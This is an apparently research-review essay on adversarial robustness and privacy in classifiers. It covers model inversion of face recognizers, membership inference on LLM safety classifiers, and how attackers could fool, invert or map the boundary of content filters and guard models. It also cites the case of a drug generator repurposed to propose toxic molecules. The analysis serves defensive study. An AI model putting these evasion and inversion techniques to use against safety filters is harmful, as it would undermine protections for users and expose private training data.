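The most trusted robustness figures still come from adversarial training. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimization loop when they classify, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences. This rule excludes the diffusion classifier's first step.

In early 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reported 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37.4% on CIFAR-100 when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. On ImageNet, with up to 4 steps, the best figure was 56.4%. The same networks reached 95.1%, 70.0% and 76.3% without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model, with an extra loss term that made its internal features more like the diffusion model's. That term raised robust accuracy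 by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points across the three results.

In one of the paper's control experiments, the team replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, and used that network's features as the target to imitate. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, which was lower than with no imitation term. The noise-trained classifier's features therefore didn't help as the denoiser's had, even though the ideal noise-trained classifier has a difference of scores as its gradient. The experiment tested these features only as a training aid and didn't measure how robust the noise-trained network itself was.

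On CIFAR-10, an attacker with the network's weights could still flip about 24% of its correct answers. If an image filter had the same failure rate, and an attacker had five violent images whose chances of success were independent, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one could be altered to pass. This is only an illustration, because an attack on a filter has to produce the specific label "harmless", while the CIFAR-10 attacks could aim for any wrong label.

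### Text filters and probes

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) adapts randomized smoothing to language-model prompts but doesn't examine whether score-like gradients provide any protection. In adaptive tests, determined attackers have generally still been able to get past text filters, although they rarely succeed against the best systems.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of score-like gradients in a text filter or a probe, and LLaDA-Guard's generative scoring has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks.

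A fair experiment would train two copies of the same guard model on the same examples, adding noise to the token vectors of only one, and match their accuracy on ordinary text. A third copy would need a different kind of regularization, because the crude targets in the experiments by Ganz's team produced most of the robustness without any scores. Attackers would then have to tailor their attacks to each copy, with paraphrases and translations among the permitted changes.

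## Whether robust classifiers are easier to invert

Model inversion means changing an input to raise a classifier's output for a class, so as to reconstruct inputs typical of that class or of the training data. By this definition, Santurkar and colleagues inverted their robust ImageNet classifier when they used it to generate images. A typical picture of a dog reveals nothing private, but inversion can violate privacy when each class is a single person.

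### Climbing an ordinary classifier's output

In the simplest form of inversion, the attacker starts with a plain grey image and repeatedly moves it along the gradient of the chosen class's logit. With an ordinary deep network, this usually produces a meaningless pattern that the network confidently assigns to the class. As with ordinary CLIP, far more meaningless patterns than recognisable pictures score highly for a class. This makes the network easy to fool, but it also gives its training data some protection.

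Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, appear to have been the first to claim that adversarial training removes this protection. They compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with a robust one that had the same architecture as one of them and was trained against changes of up to 10 brightness levels. When the search started from a grey image, the ordinary network with that architecture classified the image as a bird within 3 steps. The robust network took 1,136 steps, and its final image looked much more like a bird.

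The logits show why the two searches ended in different places. On real training images, the average logit was 11 for the ordinary network and 7 for the robust one. The search raised the "bird" logit to 150 in the ordinary network and 44 in the robust one. When Mejia's team ran the bird picture from the robust network's search through the ordinary network, the "bird" logit was 21. The ordinary network therefore classified the picture as a bird, with a higher logit than for most real images. But patterns near the picture had far higher logits, so a search on that network would move away from the bird.

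The robust network's images also contained some backgrounds, such as water for ships and roads for trucks. Dogs, which appear in many settings in the training data, stood against plain, contrasting colours. We would expect this if the classifier learns whatever helps separate its classes.

The evidence for a loss of privacy was thin, however. The team had one fully trained robust network and judged most of its reconstructions by eye. They also measured the pixel distance between each reconstruction and the most similar training image. This averaged 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for the ordinary one of the same design, but each network's own features determined which training image counted as most similar. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish recovering a particular training image from recovering trends in the class.

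They also tried a search that began with coarse shapes and added finer detail, which greatly improved the ordinary networks' images but barely changed the robust network's. This agrees with Fort and Whitaker's later results with CLIP, in which an ordinary model contained visual information that a plain search couldn't extract.

### The image generator's part

Newer attacks restrict the search to realistic images. The attacker obtains an image generator that was trained on photographs of other people and turns a short list of numbers into an image that is at least roughly a face. The attacker then adjusts this list, instead of the pixels, until the target classifier assigns the face to the chosen person.

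Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain how this helps. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each pixel as each of the generator's numbers changes. One small step of the search then changes the image by approximately:

change in image = −step size × J Jᵀ × gradient of the loss with respect to the image

Multiplying the gradient by J Jᵀ removes any part the generator can't produce. If the gradient would add speckle to a cheek and widen the jaw, but the generator can't produce speckle, only the jaw changes.

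Peng's team calculated an alignment score by dividing the length of the part of the gradient that runs along the generator's images by the length of the whole gradient. For ordinary face classifiers, the score was only slightly higher than for random directions, and the gradients looked like noise. The attacks still worked because the generator filtered out most of that noise.

As in classifier guidance, the generator supplies the features all faces share, and the classifier adds only those that distinguish one person from another. A realistic reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the classifier contained a realistic face.

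An experiment in Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, shows how much the generator can fill in. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each training photograph before training a face classifier. An attacker could still use the finished classifier to reconstruct faces, and a separate classifier matched these to the right person 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% when the attacked classifier had similar accuracy but was trained on whole photographs. The classifier was never trained on the deleted pixels, so they can't have come from it. The remaining 2.2% was evidently enough for it to learn what distinguishes these people, and the generator turned those differences into complete faces.

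When the classes are hundreds of different people, the features that distinguish a person are almost the same as the private ones. A generator trained on people outside those classes has no information about how a particular person in them looks, so any correct likeness has to come from the classifier.

### Predicting leakage from robustness

Torp and colleagues attacked face classifiers trained on two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. They measured leakage by giving each reconstruction to an evaluator, a separate classifier trained to recognize the same people, and counting how often its top prediction was the intended person. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on the 530 people in FaceScrub, the evaluator was right 88% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing.

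They then tried to predict this rate for 18 classifiers from ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack at three perturbation sizes. Some of the classifiers were undefended, and the rest used one of three defences designed to limit how much the network retains about its training images. Together, the four accuracy measures explained about 95% of the variation, with an average error of around 4 percentage points. More robust classifiers leaked more, and ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction once robustness was included.

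"Robust" is used unusually here, since the formula compares very fragile classifiers with slightly less fragile ones. Under the standard limit of 8 brightness steps, practically all 18 classifiers were wrong on every image, so the team used much smaller changes, from about a four-hundredth of a brightness step to about 0.6 of one. The formula also has four predictors and only 18 data points, which makes a close fit easier to obtain, so how well it predicts new classifiers matters more than how well it fits these.

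Torp's team considered the more familiar explanation that classifiers leak what they memorize. One defence penalizes a statistical measure of how strongly the network's internal features depend on the input image. With its usual settings, the defence hardly lowered this measure. The team then changed the settings, and the measure fell from about 74 to below 10 in three of the four layers examined. The evaluator still identified 81.5% of the reconstructions, slightly more than before the change.

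They also shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each "person" became a random mixture of people. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing individual photographs, and theirs reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set. The team tried to invert this network and failed. They measured how far each reconstruction was from the closest training photograph of its class, using features from the face-recognition network FaceNet. The average distance was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a network trained on correct labels.

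This shows that memorization alone isn't enough for this kind of attack, because inversion searches for a face that is typical of the class, and a random mixture of people has no typical face. Another kind of attack might still extract single memorized photographs.

### Training a classifier to be fragile

To test whether robustness causes leakage, Torp's team reversed adversarial training. In anti-adversarial training, the developer alters a photograph of person A so that the network mistakes it for person B, then trains the network to answer "B" instead of "A". The loss is:

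loss = cross-entropy on the original photograph with label A + λ × cross-entropy on the altered photograph with label B

The two photographs look identical to a person, so the second term rewards the network for using predictive differences that nobody can see, which the team calls "non-robust features". The first term keeps the network accurate on real photographs.

They trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, using the new method for five chosen at random. The evaluator identified 84% of reconstructions from the ordinary networks and 6.5% from those trained with the new method. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the less leaky networks happened to differ in some other way. The main model trained with this method classified 94% of real test photographs correctly, so it could still recognize the people.

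The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, illustrates how the method could work. The ideal classifier's log-odds rise by 2.94 per unit of the strong feature and by 0.06 per unit of each weak one. The weak features therefore account for about 80% of the gradient's squared length (36 of 44.7). If a person can see only the strong feature, most of each inversion step changes features they can't see. Adversarial training leaves only the strong feature in the gradient, while anti-adversarial training would shift the gradient further towards the weak ones.

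In this example, robust training would make the classifier easier to invert even though it moves the gradient further from the true difference of scores. So if robust classifiers leak more, the reason may be the features they use rather than how closely their gradients match the score.

Anti-adversarial training would be a poor defence for a safety filter because it would protect the training data by making the filter very easy to fool. Attackers reduced the main model's accuracy from 94% to 12% with changes of a four-hundredth of a brightness step.

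### Adversarially trained models seem to leak too little

If more robust classifiers leak more, adversarially trained ones should leak the most. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found the opposite with the standard tests. When they applied the published formula to 32 face classifiers trained by eight other methods, including two strengths of adversarial training, its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are perfect) fell from 0.952 to 0.317.

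Some of the formula's worst predictions were for adversarially trained networks. The more strongly trained ResNet-152 on FaceScrub classified 84.8% of photographs correctly under changes that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 5.4%. The formula therefore predicted very high leakage, but the evaluator identified only 43.0% of the reconstructions from this network, compared with 82.3% for the undefended network.

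Smith and colleagues give two reasons the standard test might underestimate leakage. The attacker's search may fail even though the classifier contains the information, just as weak attacks can make a classifier look robust. The evaluator may also fail to recognize a good likeness. To check the first possibility, they changed the attack's search method but kept the same classifier and generator. To check the second, they trained another evaluator adversarially and gave it the same reconstructions.

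The table shows their results for ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub. Robust accuracy is measured under changes of up to about 0.6 of a brightness step. The next four columns give the percentage of reconstructions matched to the right person, and the two "adapted" columns show the best result over all attacks. The last column gives the smallest average FaceNet distance any attack achieved, where lower means a closer likeness. Three rows are privacy defences. Partial fine-tuning trains only the later layers on the private photographs, overconfidence training weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows, and the trapdoor defence plants a pattern that misleads the attacker's search.

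| Training | Robust accuracy | Standard attack, standard evaluator | Standard attack, robust evaluator | Adapted attack, standard evaluator | Adapted attack, robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4 | 82.3 | 46.3 | 96.9 | 76.4 | 0.712 |
| Adversarial, weaker | 89.1 | 67.6 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 97.0 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, stronger | 84.8 | 43.0 | 90.1 | 63.2 | 96.0 | 0.829 |
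| Partial fine-tuning | 0.0 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 45.9 | 33.8 | 0.954 |
| Overconfidence training | 6.8 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 69.2 | 47.6 | 0.796 |
| Trapdoor | 0.0 | 40.1 | 23.2 | 87.3 | 65.5 | 0.777 |
| Anti-adversarial | 0.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.225 |

Much of the apparent privacy came from weak attacks. With overconfidence training, leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2% when the attack was adapted to the defence. Anti-adversarial training was the only method in the table whose leakage did not change under adapted attacks, which supports the idea that it removes visible information rather than just hindering the search.

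The choice of evaluator mattered more for the adversarially trained networks. The robust evaluator recognized 90.1% of the reconstructions from the more strongly trained network, while the standard evaluator recognized 43.0% of the same images.

With both changes, the formula predicted the 32 other classifiers with a pseudo-R² of 0.740, up from the published 0.317. About two-thirds of that rise came from refitting the formula on 16 classifiers of Smith's team's own, which gave 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator. The two changes should therefore be judged against 0.598. Adapting the attack alone raised it to 0.655, and changing the evaluator alone raised it to 0.701. The final formula was still off by about 16 percentage points on a typical classifier, so it shows a broad tendency and can't replace testing a particular model.

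### Which evaluator to believe

Whether the robust classifiers leak more depends on the evaluator. The standard evaluator shows the undefended network leaking more than either adversarially trained network, while the robust evaluator shows it leaking less. Adapting the attack doesn't change this, and a second attack method, which also adjusts the generator's internal features, gave the same reversal.

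*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust the standard figures. The attacker searches for any face that the target classifier assigns to the right person, and some of these faces don't resemble that person. They are adversarial examples, so they may fool the evaluator too. In one test with FaceScrub, which used only reconstructions that did not look like the intended person, two evaluators still identified 89% and 74% of them as that person. For random photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name, the rates were below 1%.

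Random strangers are a lenient comparison, since a failed reconstruction can still have the right jaw or hairline. But the gap is large enough that the usual evaluators probably overstate leakage from ordinary networks. This fits the drop from 82.3% to 46.3% when Smith's team scored the undefended network's reconstructions with the robust evaluator.

The robust evaluator might make a similar mistake in favour of robust networks. It learned to recognize the same people as the target classifier, through the same kind of adversarial training. The features the two networks share may be the ones a person would use, as Smith and colleagues suggest, or they may be peculiar to adversarial training. The robust evaluator was less accurate on real faces, correctly identifying 93.3% of FaceScrub test photographs, compared with 96.9% for the standard one. Smith's team doesn't treat either evaluator as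 ground truth.

The FaceNet distances are inconclusive. Under the strongest attacks on FaceScrub, for both architectures tested, the undefended network's reconstructions were closer to the real photographs than those of either adversarially trained network. On CelebA with ResNet-152, the network with weaker adversarial training came slightly closer than the undefended one, at 0.822 against 0.838. FaceNet could also share the standard evaluator's bias if its developers trained it without adversarial examples. Asking people to match reconstructions to photographs would test more directly whether a person has become recognizable.

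Robustness also does not explain some differences between defences. The network with partial fine-tuning and the network with the trapdoor had almost the same accuracy under attack at every attack size in the formula. Yet the adapted attack recovered 45.9% of faces from the fine-tuned network and 87.3% from the trapdoor network, and the robust evaluator also measured about twice as much leakage from the trapdoor network. Their ordinary accuracy differed by only 3.5 points, so something other than the formula's predictors must matter.

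### Gradients that follow the face

Smith and colleagues suggest that robust networks leak more because more of their gradient runs along realistic faces, which would connect leakage to the off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues studied. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks fit this explanation. They visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and their alignment scores on FaceScrub were 0.42 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 for the undefended network. The square of each score is the share of the squared gradient length that the generator can use, about 15% to 18% for the robust networks and 2% for the undefended one.

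But alignment predicted leakage poorly across all the methods. A formula based on it had a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 other classifiers. The trapdoor network had one of the lowest alignment scores, 0.01, but leaked heavily under the adapted attack. One difficulty is that the score describes the gradients along one search, and a different search on the same classifier can follow different gradients. Alignment may therefore help an attack without determining how much an attacker can eventually recover.

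Peng's team tested the effect of alignment more directly by training classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded input gradients for running along an estimated surface of natural images. They found that better-aligned classifiers were easier to invert, although leakage fell again when they pushed alignment too far. They also improved existing attacks without changing the classifier. They averaged the gradient over several slightly altered copies of each image, which strengthens the part of the gradient that runs along the surface of realistic faces. Kaur and colleagues used similar averaging to generate images from smoothed classifiers.

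### Results from other groups

Both of the 2026 papers on the privacy-robustness tradeoff come from one research group at Dartmouth College, and the second reuses many of the networks trained for the first, so an error in how the group trained or attacked those networks could affect both papers. Peng and colleagues' results matter partly because they support the proposed mechanism independently, although their experiments changed gradient alignment, not robustness to attack.

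*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports mixed results from a different kind of attack. The attacker sees only the classifier's output probabilities for a private image and trains a second network to reconstruct the image from them. On handwritten digits, weak adversarial training made reconstruction less successful than with an ordinary classifier, and reconstructions of the digit 1, for example, came to resemble a 7. When the training allowed changes to the images fifteen times as large, reconstruction could become more successful than with the ordinary classifier. The paper suggests that a strongly robust classifier is less sensitive to noise, so an attacker can build a closer imitation of it to practise on. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a little robustness could improve privacy while a lot could reduce it.

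*Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) also describes a tradeoff between robustness and privacy. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and an attacker can try to reconstruct the data from the updates they exchange. Someone trying to invert a finished classifier has no such updates to work from, so this result is weak evidence of how easy that would be.

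The 2026 results assume an attacker with the classifier's weights and a good generator of the right kind of image. Except for some tests on dog breeds, the experiments used face classifiers with hundreds of narrow classes, each with a distinctive appearance that a single image can capture. A safety filter that only separates "harmful" from "harmless" has two very broad classes, and none of the experiments inverted such a classifier.

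## What an inverted safety filter could reveal

An outsider might use a safety filter to find out what blocked material looks like, whose messages its developers trained it on, or exactly where the boundary lies between allowed and forbidden content. Generating typical blocked material is easiest with the filter's weights. Testing whether a message was in the training data usually requires only the filter's output probabilities, and locating the boundary requires only its verdicts.

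### Typical examples of what the filter blocks

In September 2016, Yahoo released open_nsfw, a network that rates how unsuitable an image is for the workplace. The PhD researcher Gabriel Goh published images derived from it the following month, according to Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”* (2016). Goh's *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (2016) describes a search for images with the highest possible rating, which produced plainly pornographic results. The account doesn't mention adversarial training, so a filter apparently doesn't have to be robust to be inverted this way.

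However, Goh searched only among the outputs of a separate image generator, trained on an unrelated collection of natural images, rather than among all possible arrangements of pixels. The generator's random outputs looked like abstract art and got low ratings. The filter guided the search, but the natural look of the resulting images came from the generator.

Goh also searched for images with the lowest ratings and got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. He attributes this to the harmless images in the training set. Inverting a filter can therefore reveal something about its harmless examples too, as we would expect if the filter learns only what separates the two classes.

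The second case involves software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, uses to generate possible drugs. The software normally penalizes molecules that a scoring model predicts to be toxic. To prepare a talk on misuse for an arms control conference, Fabio Urbina and colleagues rewarded predicted toxicity instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules within hours. They included a known nerve agent and new molecules predicted to be more toxic, but nobody made any of them.

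The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a generator, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic. This caution is justified because searching for high scores also finds inputs that merely fool the scoring model, as Ho and colleagues found with faces. The biodefense researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that what seems possible in theory has often failed in past weapons programmes.

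The molecule generator already produced plausible molecules, and the toxicity model only ranked them. Goh also relied heavily on an image generator, so neither case shows what the scoring model would have produced alone.

A filter with two broad classes should therefore reveal less detail than a face recognizer with hundreds of narrow ones, though no experiment described here compares the two directly, so this is an inference. A label that names one of the 530 people in FaceScrub carries about 9 bits of information, while a label of "harmful" or "harmless" carries at most 1. The recognizer has to learn what distinguishes each person from the other 529. The filter may need only a few features that most harmful images share. Raising its output would then exaggerate those features without leading to any particular training image, and the generator would have to fill in everything else.

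The inference is weaker for filters with narrower classes. Some guard models also report the category of harm, and a narrow category, such as one type of weapon, leaves less for a generator to fill in. Danger also depends on more than the amount of detail. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from a typical pornographic image, but a single correct molecule could matter a great deal.

### Conversations in the training data

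A filter can learn at most one bit from each label, but it can still memorize individual examples. An attacker who already has a message can exploit this with membership inference, which tests whether the message was in the training data. If the filter detects users in distress, a correct positive result can reveal that somebody wrote the message to a chatbot and that the developers labelled it as a sign of distress.

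Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested this on text classifiers that they built from four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family. They used public data of three kinds:

- single prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails
- long dialogues with jailbreak attempts or toxic content, alongside harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations
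- bundles of emotional-support conversations or therapy transcripts, again alongside harmless WildChat conversations

They also trained classifiers on all three kinds together. Each classifier learned from 800 to 5,000 examples.

The attacker sees the target classifier's probabilities and has a second, reference classifier trained on different examples of the same kind. The evidence that a message was in the target's training data is:

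log(target's probability for the correct label) − log(reference's probability for the correct label)

Suppose a message is an obvious threat, and the target classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 while the reference classifier gives it 0.98. Their natural log probabilities differ by only 0.01, which is weak evidence of memorization because any good classifier would recognize the threat. Now suppose the message is a dark joke, and the reference gives the correct label a probability of only 0.4 while the target gives it 0.9. The log probabilities differ by 0.81, and a likely explanation is that the target memorized the joke.

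Hughes and colleagues therefore used a third classifier, trained on separate data, to pick out ambiguous messages, and attacked only those. The attack worked best on the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence and was closer to random guessing on the tenth with the highest. Categories that depend on judgement, such as controversial topics and hate speech, tended to leak more than financial crime or drug abuse. The ambiguous messages did not stand out in the models' internal representations, so developers can't easily find and remove them by their content.

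The team reports that an attacker could identify 19% of the distress conversations used to train distress classifiers, at a false-positive rate of 5%, which they say is 3.5 times the rate of the best existing attack. But their appendix lists 18.9% for the ordinary attack on one of these classifiers, so it is unclear how much targeting ambiguous messages helped. The targeted attack also appears to use only about 20 selected examples per label, so a 5% false-positive rate amounts to one false alarm.

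Leakage was higher in some other settings. When the team retrained all of a model's weights on single prompts, the ordinary attack identified up to 49% of the training examples at the same false-positive rate, compared with at most 17% when they trained only a small set of added weights.

An attacker can trust a positive result less when a smaller share of the candidate messages was in the training data. With the 19% and 5% rates, 79% of positive results are correct if half the candidates were in the training data, 30% if one in ten was, and 4% if one in 100 was. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, criticize earlier studies for assuming an even split. They tested classifiers of images and shopping records against an attacker who could train 256 reference models. Ordinary measures against overfitting weakened the attack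 considerably, and starting from a pretrained model weakened it further while improving the classifier's accuracy. The examples flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a lot from one training run to the next.

The classifiers that Hughes's team attacked all started from pretrained language models, so pretraining doesn't remove the risk. However, production filters may learn from far more data, which could change how much they memorize. Their training data also isn't necessarily private. A successful attack on Anthropic's original classifiers, for example, might identify only synthetic text.

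### Adversarial training and membership inference

Hughes and colleagues didn't adversarially train any of their classifiers. One of their datasets contains jailbreak attempts, but these are ordinary labelled examples rather than attacks computed against the classifier. Their study therefore can't show whether a robust filter would leak more.

The best-known evidence on that question comes from image classifiers. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Half the images they tested came from the training set, so guessing whether an image was in that set would be right 50% of the time. The table gives percentages. The "under attack" columns use changes of the size given in the first column, and 8 steps for the ordinary network.

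| Size of changes in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Training images under attack | New images under attack | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 100 | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 57.4 |
| 2 brightness steps | 100 | 93.7 | 100 | 82.2 | 66.5 |
| 4 brightness steps | 100 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 70.0 | 72.4 |
| 8 brightness steps | 100 | 87.3 | 96.1 | 46.6 | 75.7 |

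Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable around its training images, but less so around new ones. At 8 steps, the network withstood attacks on 96% of its training images and 47% of new ones. An attacker can use this gap to guess whether an image was in the training set, by altering it slightly and checking whether the network stays confident. When Song and colleagues removed individual images from the training set and retrained the networks, the robust network's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary network's, so each image had more influence on the robust network.

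On a dataset of 38 people's faces, the attacker's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large for a robust network as for an ordinary one. But on pictures of clothing, networks trained with provable guarantees leaked less than the ordinary network. The attacker guessed correctly at most 52.7% of the time against them, compared with 57.1% against the ordinary network. These networks classified fewer than 90% of their training images correctly, so they had memorized less. Robustness therefore seems to increase this kind of leakage when the network also fits its training data closely.

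Later work supports the link with overfitting. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) reports that membership inference against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network became steadily more accurate during training, surpassing its accuracy against an undefended network after about 100 epochs. This suggests that stopping training earlier would reduce leakage. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise during training, also reduced it. But according to *DeMem* (2024), adding differential privacy to adversarial training can lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.9% to 20.4%. The paper reports that its own method, which protects only the examples most at risk, reduces leakage while maintaining robustness.

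Membership inference does not depend on score-like gradients. It exploits what a network has memorized about single examples, while inversion exploits the visible features the network associates with a class. For example, Torp and colleagues could not invert a network they had trained on shuffled labels, but it gave the correct shuffled label for nearly all its training photographs and only 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels could therefore guess "member" whenever the network's answer matched the label, and would be right more than 99% of the time.

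### The line a policy draws

Anyone who can submit inputs and see which ones the filter blocks can learn something about the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows. The written policy is often not secret, and ShieldGemma 2 takes it as part of its input. Queries can reveal where the filter departs from that policy, which helps both people who want to evade the filter and auditors who want it corrected.

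There is little direct evidence about how precisely outsiders can recover this line. The most relevant evidence comes from the experiments of Hughes and colleagues. Their third classifier had no access to the target, but the target leaked most on the messages that were ambiguous to that classifier. This suggests that the same messages are difficult for classifiers trained on similar data, so an outsider could predict part of the line without sending any queries.

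A robust filter might be easier for an outsider to map, since its answer to one input is better evidence of its answers to similar inputs. The inversion experiments on handwritten digits offer some support, since they suggest that attackers can imitate a strongly robust classifier more closely than a less robust one. It is unknown whether this applies to text filters.

### Defences and what they cost

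If developers withhold a filter's weights, outsiders can't follow its gradient directly, as Goh could with a public model. The paper on toxic molecules similarly recommends that developers offer such models through an online interface where they can control how people use them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such regulation may be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help anyone develop a weapon.

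Withholding the weights helps much less against membership inference. Jebreel and Sánchez note that attacks with full access to a model do only marginally better than attacks that use only its answers. Even if a company keeps its own filter secret, similar ones are public, and Hughes's team points out that an attacker could use Llama Guard or ShieldGemma as the reference classifier. A reference trained on quite different data would presumably work less well.

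Returning only a verdict hides the small differences in probability that the attack measures. Hughes and colleagues expect this to reduce leakage in deployed systems, but they didn't test it, and some membership attacks need only the predicted label. The filter's decisions stay the same, so it loses no accuracy or robustness. But outsiders can no longer check whether an output of 0.9 means the filter is right 90% of the time.

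Hughes's team tested adding random noise to the logits before the classifier returns its probabilities. They measured the attack's success by how often it ranked a random training message above a random new one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Small amounts of noise lowered this rate by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 1 point. With much more noise, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 70% for the smallest model. This method changes only the output and doesn't average over altered inputs, so it gives none of the guarantees of randomized smoothing.

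An attacker might also be able to reduce the noise by averaging the filter's answers. If the filter adds fresh noise to every answer, averaging 100 answers to the same message makes the noise about ten times smaller. The team doesn't report a test of this. An operator could limit repeated queries or always return the same noisy answer to the same message.

Changing the training data may have fewer drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues simulated a company that has too few examples of distress and adds copies of them to its training data. Exact copies made the targeted attack much more successful, with a ranking accuracy of up to 95.5%. Paraphrased copies made the attack 8 to 10 points less successful than using no copies, and also improved the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's team found that variations such as paraphrases generally improved detection, so privacy and resistance to attack may not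 conflict here.

Privacy and robustness do conflict when a classifier is trained towards non-robust features, which protects faces by making the classifier very easy to fool. Among the older privacy defences that Torp's team studied, each percentage point less leakage went with a loss of 0.3 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on the size of the attack. The highest figure is very uncertain. Smith and colleagues don't consider deliberately training towards non-robust features a practical defence, and they leave open whether any practical method can avoid the loss of robustness. This training also isn't designed to stop a network from memorizing single examples, so it may do little against membership inference.

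Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Lek and colleagues note that researchers use guard models to filter text, judge attacks on chatbots and measure how often chatbots refuse. Tests of guard models have found overconfidence, reliance on shortcuts and sensitivity to the position of a phrase. In one example, Lek's team showed several guards a prompt a few words at a time and recorded their probabilities. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the result, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. Such a flaw would be much harder to find from the final verdict alone.

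Auditors may want to use membership inference themselves. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) develops it as a way to check whether a model's training data included child sexual abuse material. A defence against membership inference would presumably hinder these checks unless the developer gives auditors special access.

The case for open weights is therefore strongest when the training data are already public, as with LLaDA-Guard, because membership inference then reveals little that is private and outsiders can test the filter fully. But if a filter is trained on real users' conversations about self-harm, its developers have good reason to keep the weights and probabilities private and let selected auditors examine it. They could also paraphrase the conversations and use standard measures against overfitting, neither of which necessarily makes the filter less accurate.

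## Errors that robustness and generative scoring can introduce

A filter can give ordinary users wrong answers even when nobody attacks or inverts it. Some of these errors come from robustness, because a filter that ignores small changes to its input may also ignore ones that matter. Others come from relying too heavily on a generative model's probabilities.

### Small changes that alter the meaning

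An adversarial example usually exposes excessive sensitivity, where the classifier's answer changes even though the content stays the same. The opposite error is excessive invariance, where the content changes but the answer doesn't. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

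Classifiers can be too invariant even without robust training. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer outputs as many numbers as the image contains, but the classifier uses only 1,000 of them, the logits, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The results looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search found similar pictures for a standard ResNet-152.

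They blame cross-entropy loss, which doesn't reward a network for using a second clue once the first is enough. To test this, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit, placed so that its position gave away the answer. A standard network made no errors on its training images but got 74% of the test images wrong without the pixel. They then trained a second classifier to guess the label from the outputs other than the logits, and trained the main network to make those guesses fail. This forces information about the label into the logits. In their reversible network, it reduced errors without the pixel from 57% to 35%.

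Robust training can make the problem worse, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They matched each test digit with the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the test digit to look more like its match, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits.

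One tested classifier came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly, even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time. But people read many of the altered digits differently, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on only 63% of these digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit can alter the true label.

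The other robust classifiers had the same problem. On the automatically altered digits that people read as a new number, an undefended network matched the human label 51% of the time, while five robust ones matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. Even networks trained against much smaller changes, below 10% of the brightness range, did worse than the undefended one.

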